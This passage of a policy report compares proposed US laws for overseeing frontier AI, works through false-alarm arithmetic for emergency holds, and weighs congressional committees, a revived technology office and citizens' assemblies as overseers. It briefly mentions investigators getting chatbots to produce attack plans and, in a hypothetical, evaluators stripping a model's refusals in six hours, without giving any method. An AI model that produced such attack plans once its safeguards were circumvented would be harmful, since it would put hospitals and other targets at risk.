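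Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Kornbluh calls it the Beyer-Jacobs bill, after sponsors Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. Its third sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, making it the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Targeted News Service dates the draft text to December 2. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal or public deployment, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers.

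The table compares these bills with the other proposals. Even if a bill creates no special appeal, a company can normally challenge a final agency decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | How soon it could act | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Auditor refers within 72 hours; an order can follow at once | The company, at a hearing and then in court |
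| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce, with private verifiers | Planned release of an advanced model | Before each release, once licensing starts | The company, under general law |
| SAFE AI Act draft (the Beyer-Jacobs bill) | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | A failed standard, or serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | The company; sponsors promise "due process" |
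| Senator Kelly's framework | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | A model's hazard level | Standards due in six months | The company, under general law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | When the department gives the order | The company, under general law |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | As soon as the judge rules | The losing side, in a higher court |
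| Kornbluh's programme | Expert agency with its own funding | Missing proof of safety, or a missed agency deadline | Default rules start automatically | Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the rules |

Kornbluh's programme, which is not a bill, combines parts of several other proposals, including the Kill Switch Act's off switch, Kelly's hazard levels and the SAFE draft's testers, with a ban on recursive self-improvement that other legislators have proposed. Her own emphasis is on what happens when the government fails to act. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, and Kelly's plan gives agencies six months, but neither summary includes a consequence for missing the deadline, which a default rule would provide.

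It could also cover the 18-month wait before most of the SAFE draft's measures take effect, which Hashim and colleagues see as the bill's biggest problem. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR reports, they would be about 18 times longer by the end of that wait. Congress could make companies' existing safety commitments binding in the meantime, which would require no new standards.

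The SAFE draft is also the most concrete about what a regulator would measure, which California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement leaves open. The federal testing centre could make companies set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on computing would be easier to check than limits on capability growth, since METR and Anthropic had trouble establishing even how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

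In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting. None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. If one of them passed as written, California could still stop a model that a federal official had decided to leave alone.

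### When most alarms are false

Emergency powers depend on tests that sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good test. Out of 1,000 models:

- 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them.
- 980 are safe, and the test flags 49 of them.

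The test flags 67 models in total, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the test is right about 95% of the time, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. The result depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 10% were dangerous, 67% of the alarms would be correct, but if only 0.2% were, about 3% would be correct.

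A temporary hold can still make sense when only 27% of the models it delays are dangerous. For every 18 dangerous models it stops, it delays 49 safe ones, so it pays for itself if the harm it prevents from each dangerous model is more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times the cost of one delay. If a 45-day hold costs the company and its customers $100 million, the harm has to exceed about $270 million, well below the $1 billion threshold that the FRONTIER Act would set for a catastrophic incident. This assumes that people use the 45 days to fix the dangerous models or block their release, since a hold that expires without either prevents very little.

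Permanently banning a model on the same evidence is much harder to defend. If losing a safe model costs $10 billion, a ban is justified only if a dangerous one would cause more than about $27 billion in harm. A regulator who banned every flagged model would block 49 useful products to stop 18 dangerous ones, and might soon lose the public support this power needs.

The hold gives evaluators time for a second test. If that test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it will flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and only two or three of the 49 safe ones. A model that both tests flag has an 87% chance of being dangerous, and the harm needed to justify a $10 billion ban falls to about $1.5 billion. But the second test has to be different enough to avoid repeating the first one's mistakes. If both tests mistake ordinary security work for an attack, the second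 will flag the same safe models again and add almost no information.

This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's two stages, which allow a short order on a preliminary judgement but require a written finding for a longer one. It is also a reason to keep emergency powers available after a model's release, because the first test misses two dangerous models for every 1,000 models tested. A country that tested 50 models a year would impose three or four holds, and two or three of them would be mistakes. Officials would have to explain this error rate in advance so that false alarms didn't look like incompetence.

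### The case against acting so fast

If the government blocks a company's product before a judge has heard the company's side, the company can object that this violates due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before officials take someone's property. A frontier AI company might permanently lose customers to a rival during a 45-day hold, even if it won in court two months later.

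American courts allow officials to act before a hearing in real emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize spoiled poultry from a cold store without one, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop dangerous work at surface mines. The mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Judges in such cases often weigh what the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how urgently the public needs protection, a test the Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

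Those precedents make it likely that some version of an emergency AI order would survive, but the comparison is imperfect. An inspector can see a collapsing wall, whereas evaluators usually have to infer from tests that a model is dangerous, and the false-alarm example shows how often they could be wrong. A high error rate strengthens the company's claim to a quick hearing, but it does not show that the hearing must come before the order if waiting would let the company publish files that nobody can recall. The FRONTIER summary provides for an "expedited" hearing but gives no deadline, and Congress could copy the five-day limit from mining law. Congress could also pay companies for mistaken holds, although officials might then hesitate to order justified ones.

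Political misuse is harder to guard against. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and Trump has already threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies for trying to slow down. A president could use the same emergency order to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised him, or to help a rival whose owner had funded his campaign. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, hearing and reports to Congress would make this riskier for the Secretary, but a company might still lose 45 days before a court intervened. Congress could require an independent auditor to agree before any order took effect, which would make abuse harder but also slow the response.

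A president could also abuse the power by never using it. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If the Secretary ignored an alarming report from an auditor, the company would have no reason to challenge that decision and the public usually could not. This is why Kornbluh's combination of mandatory duties and citizen lawsuits matters. Environmental laws let citizens sue an agency that fails to do something the law requires. But people who sue in federal court must show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm has not happened yet. State attorneys general may be better placed to act, and a state with its own shutdown power would not have to wait for the federal government.

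The last objection is that rules written in advance preserve their writers' assumptions. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Suppose, using an invented rate, that better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 2 × 10^26 calculations in 2027 would need about 7 × 10^25 in 2028. The law would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous. The July summary lets officials raise the threshold but does not mention lowering it, which this example would require.

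Rules based on events or hazard levels go out of date more slowly than rules based on computing. Congress can also expressly let an agency raise or lower a numerical threshold, and after *Loper Bright* it would be wise to do so. But an agency that can lower a threshold can also bring hundreds of new companies under the law without a vote. Congress could keep more control by making the threshold expire, perhaps two years after the law takes effect, so that legislators had to vote on it again. The law would also need a default in case they could not agree, and keeping the old threshold would be safer than having none.

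## Elected legislators as standing overseers

If a frontier AI law expires every two years, the legislators who vote on renewing it need to know how the models have changed. Members of Congress now learn much of this from the companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Representative Min's office, describes a meeting where many members worried about what Anthropic had just announced about its Mythos model's hacking abilities. A standing committee with its own experts and a legal right to information could learn about such developments earlier. Congress had such a committee for atomic energy from 1946 to 1977, and its record is the best evidence on whether elected representatives can oversee a fast, secret technology between elections.

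### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

On August 1, 1946, President Truman signed a law that created both the Atomic Energy Commission and the committee that oversaw it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The commission's five civilian members controlled the country's nuclear programme, including the production of bombs. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber.

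American bills usually go through separate House and Senate committees, which often produce different versions that the chambers must reconcile. This committee handled every atomic energy bill, and its 18 members voted together and sent the same text to both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the committee as a possible model for overseeing intelligence, found that only four of its annual bills from 1958 to 1977 needed a formal House–Senate negotiation, and that the negotiators for those four came from the committee itself.

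The committee employed about 20 people when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join and could stay as long as they liked, so few left. A senator with no scientific training could spend ten years learning the subject.

The committee's most valuable power was probably its right to information. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which in practice meant telling members about decisions before they were final. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required all other agencies to hand over any atomic information the committee requested. This access was unusual. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, and where they were, only after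 he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee could also block some decisions. From 1951, a plan to share secret atomic data with another country could not take effect until the committee had had it for 30 days while Congress was in session, which gave members time to stop it. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions, such as some long-term electricity contracts. This was a form of legislative veto, a power to cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. The committee seldom had to use it, because the Commission usually yielded first.

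These powers shortened the response time and lengthened the window for action. Members learned of plans before they were carried out, and the 30-day wait delayed each plan while they judged it. But the committee was fairly passive until late 1949, more than three years after its creation, and a new AI committee would have to learn its job faster.

### A committee that promoted what it oversaw

Once the committee became active, it mostly pushed a willing but cautious Commission to expand its programmes. One observer credited the committee's members with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from opposition inside the Navy. The legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, attributed much of its power to a shared sense of mission. Its members agreed that the country needed more atomic energy, so they rarely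 split, and when they were united, Congress almost always followed them.

That unity let the committee act quickly, but it meant nobody involved had a reason to ask whether the programme was moving too fast. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the people it oversaw, especially Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars.

Secrecy also made the committee less representative than its membership suggests. Voters had elected all 18 members but could not judge decisions they never heard about, and neither could the other 513 members of Congress. The committee and the executive branch settled many important questions in private negotiations, and Congress then saw one finished bill instead of competing ones.

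The committee lost power once its members stopped agreeing. By the early 1970s some of them shared the public's worries about reactor safety. In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, was able to reorganise its staff without the committee's permission, partly because the members were divided. Critics argued that the Commission could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and in 1974 Congress replaced the Commission with a separate safety regulator and a research agency. Two years later the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee on August 5, 1977.

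An AI committee could easily repeat this. At the quiet meeting on AI, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. That is a reasonable question for someone whose voters need jobs, but a committee of members with that priority would have little reason to order a pause. It would have to include sceptics, even though they would make it slower to agree.

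### *INS v. Chadha* and the end of the one-step veto

Congress could not give a new committee the veto that the old one had. In 1974 an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the United States. The House of Representatives cancelled that decision the next year with a simple vote, as immigration law then allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House's vote was unconstitutional because an action by Congress that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 laws with some kind of legislative veto and warned that Congress would lose an important check on the agencies it had created.

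Congress still has three lawful substitutes. One is to make an agency report a decision and wait before carrying it out, so that both chambers have time to pass a resolution against it. But the president can veto that resolution, and usually would if the agency was doing what the president wanted. Congress set up a procedure like this for new regulations in 1996. Congress used it to overturn one rule in the first 20 years, and since then has mostly overturned rules that a new president inherited from the previous one.

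A stronger substitute is to require both chambers to approve a decision and the president to sign the approval before the decision takes effect. Either chamber can then block the decision by doing nothing, which comes close to the veto that the Court struck down.

Suppose the Commerce Secretary wants to end a safety hold on a dangerous model. If the law only requires a waiting period first, opponents in Congress would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to keep the hold in place. If it requires Congress to approve the decision, a majority in one chamber would be enough. But a busy Congress might leave a safe model on hold for a year, so approval requirements suit rare decisions that nobody can reverse, such as first allowing a company to fully automate its AI research.

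The third substitute is informal. Committees that control an agency's budget attach instructions to its funding, and the agency usually follows them because it will need money again next year. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the Department of Homeland Security's 2004 funding bill alone came with 60 extra reporting requirements. This pressure would work on the federal testing centre but would do little to a frontier company, which gets most of its money from investors and customers.

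### The intelligence committees and the eight leaders

Congress did not set up a joint committee for intelligence like the one it had for atomic energy, although people have suggested one for decades. CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records that Senator Mike Mansfield argued for one in two speeches, and the Senate rejected his plan in 1956. Each chamber instead set up its own intelligence committee in the 1970s. In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 terrorist attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested a joint committee. The Senate changed its committees that October but did not adopt the idea. Congressional Research Service (2008) was still setting out the arguments for and against it.

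The rules that created the two intelligence committees use the atomic energy law's phrase "fully and currently informed". Covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the US intends to deny, shows how much oversight that standard provides today. The president must approve each operation in writing and normally has to tell both committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The law expressly allows the president to proceed without the committees' approval.

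| | Who learns | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 18 members and about 20 staff | Often before a decision | Delay or block some decisions, write the law, question nominees |
| Intelligence committees | Members and cleared staff | Normally before a covert action starts | Object, investigate, write the annual intelligence bill |
| The eight leaders | Eight members, usually without staff | Usually before it starts, sometimes later | Object in private, or seek changes without telling colleagues why |

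The eight leaders can find it hard to use what they learn. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was one of the few members who knew that the National Security Agency was monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof of his objection. The programme continued. Briefing eight leaders on how a model attacks a power grid would keep the details secret, but without technical advisers they would probably have to trust whoever briefed them.

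The president may also tell no one in Congress, as Ronald Reagan did in January 1986 when he approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to inform members. They learned of the sales nearly ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a similar dispute in the 1950s with Lewis Strauss, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, who withheld information because he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. The committee fought him for years, and in 1958 he declined another term. His successor, John McCone, had to assure members that he shared their view of how to run the Commission before they would support his appointment. Both disputes suggest that a committee's right to information works best when the committee can cause problems for anyone who ignores that right.

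### Proposals for a committee on AI

AI does not fit into the existing committees. Two representatives quoted by PYMNTS, a business news site, said the House's last AI task force drew its 24 members from 20 committees. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* says the group worked alongside the usual committees because the subject is broad. As a result, one committee may know about hacking and another about chips, but nobody has the job of following a frontier company from month to month.

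The proposals of late 2026 differ mainly in how much power they would take from those committees. In September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a select committee to coordinate AI policy. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often temporarily. In November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) proposed one in a letter to his party's leaders. It would have "the power and resources" to keep up with AI and would complement the existing committees.

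The letter also says the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. A committee with that purpose would have trouble winning the Republican votes it would need. Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats by Senator John Hickenlooper's count, but ending debate on a resolution to create the committee would normally take 60 votes. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats are still debating how best to act.

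*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues for a committee of both chambers. The think tank is mainly worried about automated AI research, which it considers dangerous and urgent enough to require decisive action from Congress. A joint committee would fit that concern because it could hear the evidence once and give both chambers the same bill.

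Congress can require a committee to work quickly, as it did in August 2011 when it created a joint select committee to cut the budget deficit. The 12 members, half from each party, had 113 days to agree on a bill. Both chambers would then have had to vote within another 30 days, without amendments or a filibuster. If the plan failed, automatic spending cuts would follow. On the same timetable, an AI committee created on February 1, 2027, would finish its bill by May 25 and get its votes by June 24. At METR's 131-day doubling rate, AI time horizons would double about once in that period. But the 2011 committee never agreed on a plan, so Congress had no bill to vote on, and the automatic cuts later took effect.

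On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan made the most ambitious proposal. She wants a committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both parties and both chambers, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Slotkin (2026) writes that it would have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight". A committee can only send bills to the full House and Senate, but hers would be much stronger than one that coordinates other people's work.

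Copying the atomic committee would be harder than it sounds because its right to information came from a law, which federal agencies could not ignore as they might have ignored a resolution of Congress. The two chambers can create a joint committee without the president, but a law giving it the same right would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. That law would also have to bind AI companies. In 1946 the government owned the atomic programme, so a duty on one agency covered nearly everything. If Congress imposed the same duty on the federal testing centre today, members would learn only what companies had chosen to share with the centre.

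Existing committees could start sooner than a new one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) notes that the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can now demand documents and witnesses without a committee vote. A new committee that left other committees' powers intact might only add another place for AI bills to stall. One that took over those powers would avoid this, but the chairs who lost them would resist, which may help explain why Congress rejected the atomic model for intelligence oversight. The best argument for a new committee is that someone would work on frontier AI full time.

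Other bodies can help prepare for standing oversight but cannot provide it. The House Democrats' AI commission, described in Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025), belongs to one party and has no power to demand documents. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a commission with members from both parties and from outside government, citing the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. The 9/11 Commission took almost 20 months to report. Baird wants some measures, including embedded reviewers, put in place immediately, before the proposed commission reports.

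### The Office of Technology Assessment

Committee members also need someone to explain the evidence to them. From 1974 to 1995 Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. The new Republican majority under House Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped its funding, arguing that other bodies could do the work.

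*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) proposes rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment so that members of Congress have a source of information besides the industry. Six of the largest technology companies together now employ roughly 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. In its last years the office cost a little over $20 million a year, about twice what the federal testing centre now receives.

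Moran calls the old office a resounding success, but its major studies often took more than a year. A report on AI that took that long could describe models no longer in use. A new office would need to publish short updates every few weeks and reserve long studies for questions that change slowly, such as who should be liable for an AI agent's actions. The Government Accountability Office could already do some of this work. It has had a science and technology team since 2019, and its investigators got four chatbots to produce attack plans.

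Several European parliaments kept similar offices after Congress closed its own. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is known for short briefings, often about four pages. Germany's parliament pays an outside research institute to run its office. In France, 18 members of each chamber sit on a joint office and write its reports themselves, which teaches politicians the subject but takes their time. These offices mainly advise legislators, so a committee that wanted to check a company's test results would still need evaluators.

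### A dangerous result on a Monday

In this hypothetical example, Congress has created a joint committee on AI with 18 members and 20 technical staff with security clearances. Companies must report dangerous test results to the committee within a day, and the Commerce Secretary can order an emergency stop. On Monday morning, a frontier company finds that its new model can break into hospital networks. The company still plans to publish the model's files on Saturday because it believes training will make the model refuse harmful requests.

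| Day | What the committee knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The test result and the publication date | Sends staff to the company |
| Tuesday | How the company ran the test, and that two of its researchers objected | Demands internal messages about the decision to publish |
| Wednesday | Evaluators removed the model's refusals in six hours | Questions the chief executive in a closed hearing |
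| Thursday | The company will not delay | Votes 14 to 4 to ask the Secretary for an emergency order |
| Friday | The Secretary is undecided | Briefs congressional leaders and presses the Secretary for an answer |

This is far better than what Congress could do now, when it might first read about the model on Saturday. By Friday, 18 legislators from both parties know about the danger, and the Secretary cannot later claim that nobody warned of it. The company may also decide that publishing is not worth a public fight with them.

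But the committee cannot stop the company on its own. After *Chadha*, its 14 votes do not legally bind the Secretary or anyone else. A new law would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature by Saturday, and even the CARES Act took eight days to pass the Senate and House. If the company refuses to hand over its messages, a court fight could last far longer than a week. The House demanded testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in 2019 and waited about two years for it.

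Members of Congress could warn the public, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. A senator could announce on Friday that the model is dangerous without explaining how it breaks into hospitals. Hospitals would have one day to prepare, and the company could still publish.

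The outcome therefore depends on the Secretary, unless Congress has already written an automatic restriction into law. If the law had barred companies from publishing such a model until evaluators confirmed that its safeguards worked, the company would have had to keep the files private after Wednesday's test, whatever the Secretary decided.

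## Citizens chosen by lot as overseers

Sortition, which means choosing people for a public task by lottery, gives the public representatives who resemble it rather than ones it has elected. Most people today know it from jury service, and ancient Athens relied on it heavily. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes the Athenian council of 500 citizens, who were picked by lot each year, met daily and consulted experts on technical matters.

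A citizens' assembly applies the same idea to public policy. Its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or decisions. One attraction for AI oversight is that they never stand for election. A super PAC could put pressure on Alex Bores because he wanted votes, but it could not pressure someone chosen by lot in that way. The drawback is that voters cannot remove a member who decides badly.

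### From mandate to official reply

Assemblies differ in size and length, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Mandate.** A government or other sponsor sets the question. France asked its climate convention how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice.
2. **Invitations.** Organisers write to a large random sample. Belgium's organisers sent 16,000 invitations to fill a 60-person panel on AI, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024).
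3. **Lottery.** A second draw picks members from the people who accept, using quotas so that the group matches the population. France set quotas for six traits, including age, education and type of location.
4. **Evidence.** Experts and interest groups present their cases and answer members' questions.
5. **Discussion.** Members talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps a few people from dominating.
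6. **Decision.** Members vote or agree on a text. The Belgian panel approved its report on April 21, 2024, and put some remaining comments at the end, as Missions Publiques (2024) records.
7. **Official reply.** The sponsor accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation, ideally by a deadline and with reasons.

The sponsor controls the first and last steps, and most disputes about whether an assembly mattered concern one of them.

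### How well 100 people can stand for a country

Suppose organisers draw a perfectly random sample of n people and everyone comes. For a question on which the public is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

That gives about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 points for 1,000. The size of the country makes almost no difference.

Sampling error matters most in close votes. If 55% of a country would support a pause in some kind of AI training after going through the assembly's process, a random assembly of 100 would still fail to produce a majority for the pause about 18% of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 about 0.1% of the time. Organisers could require 60 votes out of 100, a threshold that an assembly drawn from an evenly divided public would reach by chance less than 3% of the time. But that rule would also have about an 80% chance of blocking the pause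 that 55% of the country would support.

Small samples can also miss minorities altogether. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of n people has a 0.95^n chance of including none of its members. That is about 54% for 12 people, the size of a traditional jury, and about 0.6% for 100. An assembly of 100 would still have only five members from the group on average. If those five were split among ten discussion tables, at least five tables would have nobody from the group.

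### Volunteers and quotas

Real assemblies are less random than this, because most people who are invited decline. The best figures come from a 2023 forum on AI chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford University. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries. A third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those the organisers then invited did. This implies that about one in eight people in the original sample would have taken part if invited. Everyone in that sample had also already volunteered to join YouGov's panel.

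The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education, and call the participants highly representative. But about 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, while a Pew Research Center survey that July found 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Pew's question was slightly narrower, but a gap that large suggests people who were already interested in AI were much more likely to take part. The weighting cannot fully correct for that.

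The bias may have done little harm in this case. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users generally held similar views, although non-users were somewhat more cautious. Interest in AI could matter much more if the question were whether to stop training a model.

Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers choose, and they make individual chances unequal. Suppose 100 people volunteer for ten places, and 80 of them are graduates, compared with half of the country's adults. A quota of five graduates gives each graduate about a 6% chance and everyone else 25%. With six quotas, a method that fills seats one at a time can leave people with unusual combinations of traits almost no chance. In 2021 the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a better method in *Nature*. Their algorithm looks for panels that satisfy every quota, then picks one by a lottery weighted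 to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible.

Organisers can also set a quota for attitudes. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020 for concern about climate change, and an AI assembly could do the same for chatbot use or worry about AI. France paid its assembly members and made up their lost earnings, which made it easier for people who could not afford to miss work to attend.

### The Meta and Stanford forums

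Meta has run large public forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. The forums use deliberative polling, in which participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, rather than writing joint recommendations as an assembly does. Between the two questionnaires, they read briefing materials that an advisory committee has checked, talk in small video groups and question experts who disagree with each other. A control group answers both without taking part.

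Meta says 6,488 people in 32 countries took part in the first forum, in December 2022. They spent a weekend considering bullying and harassment in virtual reality. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* lists 56 proposals in 23 languages. In the 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. A 2024 forum in five more countries covered AI agents. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

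| Forum | Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 32 countries | Platforms should have access to video from members-only virtual spaces | 59% | 71% |
| 2022, 32 countries | Platforms should ban creators of spaces with repeated harassment from making more | 38% | 45% |
| 2023, US | Chatbots should remind users in every reply that they are bots | 34% | 19% |
| 2023, US | Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 44% | 34% |
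| 2025, US | Users should control when AI glasses process and record their surroundings | 73% | 86% |
| 2025, US | There should be no rules for AI glasses in public | 36% | 24% |
| 2025, US | Governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public | 32% | 39% |

As participants learned more, they became stricter on some questions and more lenient on others. In 2022 they came to favour giving platforms access to video, and 78% wanted creators to take a course on moderation after repeated harassment, but a majority never supported removing the spaces or banning the creators. Americans in 2023 wanted fewer reminders that they were talking to a bot. Participants also tended to see AI more favourably after deliberating. The share of Americans who saw AI as having a positive effect on their lives rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025.

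Some apparent changes of mind came from people who previously had no opinion. Support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose by seven points, while the share who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell by the same amount. Opposition and the average score barely changed.

The control groups strengthen the evidence that deliberation caused the shifts. In 2023 the organisers sensibly drew the control group from people who had also said they wanted to take part. The comparison is still imperfect, because 74% of the control group completed the second survey, compared with 39% of the people invited to the forum. Those who spent a weekend at the forum may have been more open to persuasion than the controls.

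### What the companies did with the results

It is much less clear whether Meta changed anything. After the 2023 forum, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that its teams "have been reviewing these findings" to help plan future work, but she did not name a decision that would change. Meta describes the 2022 forum as a pilot that established proof of concept. At that forum, 79% of participants said they were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

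In November 2025 Stanford extended the method to six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft), which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The forum on AI agents had 503 participants in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants supported agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising an action. They also preferred agents that asked about users' cultural norms to agents that guessed. Executives from Cohere and Meta praised the exercise but made no specific commitments, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes it as a possible blueprint for more discussion.

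Product teams may have used the findings without saying so, but outsiders cannot check. The clearest case of a company acting on public input is Anthropic's 2023 online consultation, which asked a roughly representative group of Americans about principles for a chatbot. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it later deployed.

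The forums also dealt mostly with how products should treat their users. A company can use such forums to learn about chatbot reminders without asking the public whether it should train a more dangerous model.

### Belgium's panel on AI

Governments have put broader questions to citizens. Belgium convened its 60-person panel during its rotating presidency of the EU Council, and the members met over eight weeks from February 24, 2024. The first of the nine main messages in their report was that AI should help workers without replacing them, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). The panel presented all nine to politicians and companies on May 25.

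The panel had little chance of changing the law. Innovation in Politics Institute (2024) explains that the panel was meant to help shape a European vision, not to debate particular legislation. EU negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act in December 2023, and Parliament approved it on March 13, 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The panel's messages were also general, which makes them hard to enforce. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* summarises them as a call for a "responsible, ambitious and beneficial approach", which almost any government could say it was already taking.

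Other exercises have been smaller or more specific. In 2025, the EPFL AI Center organised an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, recruiting 40 members from 7,000 random addresses, and the assembly produced 20 proposals. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how Stanford polled Americans that October on the proposals in Colorado's AI law after they had deliberated. Only 52 of the participants lived in Colorado, so the margin of error for the people the law covered is about 14 points. Rose notes that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026.

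### When recommendations become law

Ireland has the best record of turning an assembly's recommendations into law. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. In April 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, voted by 64% to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and in a May 2018 referendum 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The new law took effect in January 2019, about 20 months after the assembly's vote.

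This was easier because each assembly faced a specific question that most politicians preferred not to decide alone, and because parliament had agreed in advance how it would handle the answer. Ireland also requires a referendum to change its constitution, so all voters made the final decision and nobody had to accept the authority of 99 strangers.

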